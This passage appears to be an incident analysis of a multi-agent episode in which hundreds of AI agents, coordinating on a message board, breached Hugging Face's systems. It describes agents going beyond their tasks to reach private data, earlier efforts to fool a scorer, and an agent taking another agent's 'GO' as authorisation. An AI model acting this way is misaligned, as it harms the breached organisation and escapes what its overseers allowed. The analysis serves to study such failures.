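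In the Hugging Face attack, one agent often chose a subgoal and another pursued it. The agent that noticed the restricted dataset on 9 July posted about it on the message board. The next day, a second agent, probably instructed by a third, took up the search and made the first real progress. On 11 July, hundreds of others left what they were doing to join in. By then, 533 agents had been using the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them took part.

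```
THE FIRST AGENT
Pass a task that looks impossible
└── Find useful data on Hugging Face
    └── Ask the other agents for help
            │ message
            ▼
THE SECOND AGENT
Top goal uncertain
└── Get access to Hugging Face's private data
            │ messages
            ▼
HUNDREDS OF OTHERS
Several different goals
└── Go further into Hugging Face's systems   (breach)
```

If we ask why a later agent joined, the answer may be that another agent told it to. As with the midnight agent's report, the series of answers then has to continue with whoever gave the order. An investigator can often identify the sender of an order on the message board. Wijk and colleagues identified the likely author of 99 messages in a random sample of 100. A message counts as a link in the plan only if its reader acted on it, so the investigator also has to check the reader's transcript.

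Even when every link is known, the links may not form a single goal tree, because agents took the same step for different reasons. One agent, which had coordinated much of the earlier effort to fool the scorer, hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the practice programs, so that the agents could swap in easier ones. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection, but the attack continued without it. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something interesting.

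Some steps had no link to the agent's own task. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs but might teach the others something about the scorer. One agent with a large budget left reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Searching only that agent's goal tree would not explain what it did.

Conditions on a task can also get lost when agents message each other. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task covered only the practice program. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation, although the second had no authority to give it. Messages could also stop a harmful step. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the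 idea.

If an agent joined only to help the others, the responsible subgoal is low in its own goal tree. The agent could have helped in ways that didn't touch Hugging Face, so its mistake was accepting this particular assignment. OpenAI's plan to train models to distrust unauthorised instructions addresses that mistake, but it wouldn't address the first agent's, because that agent seems to have thought of looking for credentials itself.

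Removing any one agent would probably not have prevented the breach. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in several runs inferred that Hugging Face might hold material relevant to their tasks. Closing the message board would have kept them from pooling their discoveries, but they could still have thought of looking on Hugging Face. In May, during training, an agent that couldn't find a file it needed had already searched for it there.
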